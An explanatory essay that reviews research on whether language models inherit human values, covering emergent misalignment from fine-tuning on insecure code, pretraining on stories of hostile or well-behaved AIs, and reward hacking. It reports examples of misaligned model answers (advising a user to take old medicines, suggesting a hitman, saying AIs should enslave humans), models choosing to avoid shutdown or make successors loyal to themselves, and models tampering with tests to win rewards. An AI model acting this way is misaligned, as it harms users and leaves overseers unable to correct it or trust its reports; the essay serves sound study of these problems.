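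1. They worked out each model's preferences among religions, animals, countries and policies, using the same kind of forced choice. The resulting scores predicted an average of 94 per cent of choices that the researchers had held back.
2. They entered the model in an imaginary competition to write an essay, a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese.
3. They told it that if its entry won, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version this came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third.
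4. Three other language models judged the two entries without knowing which was which.

The entries written for a favoured cause won 51.2 per cent of the time, indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks showed a reliable effect.

Zhou and Ackerman checked that the models could have done better. Entries written after a plea to make a real effort won 76.8 per cent of the time, and entries written by a model described as "world-class" rather than "skilled" won 61.2 per cent. Entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of the time against entries written for no cause. So the models were affected by what they read about consequences, but developers had probably trained them to avoid these harmful causes, which could explain the poor work.

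This result supports the comparison with an actress. The models could report coherent preferences without those preferences driving their work, as one would expect if the reports were part of a performance. A descent objector could fairly reply that many people hold firm opinions about foreign aid and have never acted on them. Effort is also only one sign of a motive. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier experiments by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did show up in their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their performance.

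The same finding makes the alarming preferences less worrying, so anyone who uses the test to dismiss a model's good values has to discount its bad ones as well. If preferences like GPT-4o's low valuation of American lives influence behavior no more than these models' rankings of animals do, they may never have any effect outside a questionnaire.

### From bad code to bad character

The most surprising evidence comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes fine-tuning (further training) GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. It told one bored user to try old medicines from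 the cabinet, suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of her husband, and declared that AIs should enslave humans. On a chosen set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50 per cent.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when they trained a model on secure code, or when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, say for a class. The insecure code was the same in that last case, so the flaws alone can't have caused the change. Betley and colleagues think the change depends on the intention that the examples seem to reveal. An assistant that slips flaws into a trusting user's program is acting like a bad person, and the model seems to have learned to act like one in general. They also cite research that found a pattern of activity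 inside such models, which the researchers called a "toxic persona". It grew stronger with this training and then appeared in response to unrelated questions.

Neither side had predicted this, and Betley and colleagues say it surprised researchers in the field. But it is easier to explain if models inherit human associations. Some of the answers also praised Nazis, which has no connection to a security flaw except that human writers tend to give their villains more than one vice. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to be evil. The lists often included 666 and 911, which a mind without human ancestors would be unlikely to associate with evil. The effect appeared again, most strongly when the questions had the same format as the lists.

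Human text does seem to transmit character, both good and bad, at least in the sense that models learn from it which kinds of behaviour go together. Pessimists can point out that 6,000 examples, a tiny amount next to GPT-4o's earlier training data, were enough to replace a polite assistant with a malicious one. If the politeness had come from a settled motive, one would expect it to be harder to remove. Yet the malice was shallow too. Betley and colleagues describe it as diffuse and not directed at any goal, and report that other researchers could largely reverse it by training on a smaller number of good examples.

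The villain character does not originate in post-training. Betley and colleagues trained a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on the same insecure code, and it also gave misaligned answers at a high rate. Because the model answered everything in code, they had to put their questions inside a programming task, which makes the exact rate hard to interpret. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found further signs that the tendency exists before narrow training. They recorded a pretrained model's internal activity as it processed each test question, and used it to partly predict how misaligned the model's answers would be after later narrow training.

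### Stories about hostile machines

An AI trained on human writing might have special reason to imitate the villains that are themselves AIs. People have been telling stories about murderous machines for about a century, and writers on AI risk have more recently added many detailed accounts of how an AI would deceive its makers. This fear of AI is part of the culture a model would inherit, and a model that has to predict what an AI assistant does next could learn from it that the assistant turns on people.

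Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9 per cent of the documents. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents about AIs in difficult situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs behaved badly in one model's invented documents and well in the other's.

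The researchers then described a situation to each model and offered it two actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown or making a successor loyal to itself. The invented documents covered situations like those in one group of questions. A second group, based on textbooks, had no matching documents. Before any post-training, the models chose the misaligned action this often:

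| Text used in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

What people write about AI evidently affects how a model predicts an AI will behave. But the extra hostile stories did fairly little harm. They raised the rate by six points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others, and since there were only two options, random choice would have scored 50 per cent. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to questions they did not cover, and adding them worked better than removing the bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that their good documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, so training on text that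 includes temptation may work better than training on text that leaves it out.

All four models then went through the same post-training. With an added instruction to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on stories about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra hostile stories now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away once a model has learned clearly what it is. But the stories about well-behaved AIs gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

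Pope's view fits these results well, since he expects an AI's tendencies to follow the amount of data that demonstrates them. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept the results too. Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how a model predicts that an "AI assistant" will behave, and the disagreement is about whether such a prediction ever becomes a motive. Two-option questions put to a model with 6.9 billion parameters can't settle that. Other AIs wrote the nearly 15 million invented documents, so the text that helped most was only indirectly human. It existed because people had decided what kind of AI they wanted and arranged for models to read about it. That is closer to the teaching Goertzel describes than to a child picking up values from the surrounding culture.

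### Aims that come from rewards

Modern AIs are trained with rewards as well as on human text, and the rewards can steer them away from what they learned from the text. For example, a model that has to write a program that passes a set of tests may tamper with the tests instead if that is easier, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce odd drives in roughly this way. Pope advises against rewarding bad actions, but that advice is hard to follow if the scoring system doesn't detect them.

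Anthropic's *From shortcuts to sabotage* (2025) reports that a model that learns to hack its rewards can become misaligned more broadly, even if nobody is trying to make it malicious. As with the insecure code, the model seems to go from one kind of dishonesty to a dishonest character. This suggests that a reward can affect a model through what it has absorbed from human writing about cheats.

The similarity also suggests a remedy, called inoculation prompting. Researchers can tell the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable in this setting, so that taking it no longer implies bad character, just as a poker player can bluff without becoming a liar at home. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the idea in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* and expects it to keep working as models become more capable, though presumably not for a sufficiently advanced intelligence.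 He also passes on another blogger's point that a model can learn to predict a kind of behaviour without adopting it, provided its training clearly separates the two. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same about their actress, but here the separation is desirable because the behaviour is bad.

Inoculation deals with the dishonest character but leaves the interest in scoring well in place, and that interest more plausibly comes from training on rewards than from human writing.

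Pope assumed that models learn mostly by prediction and only a little from reward. That described the models of early 2023 fairly well, but developers have since made much more use of rewards that a computer can calculate without human judgement. Tice and colleagues left this kind of training out of their experiments, and they say it is an open question whether the effects of pretraining would persist with more of it.
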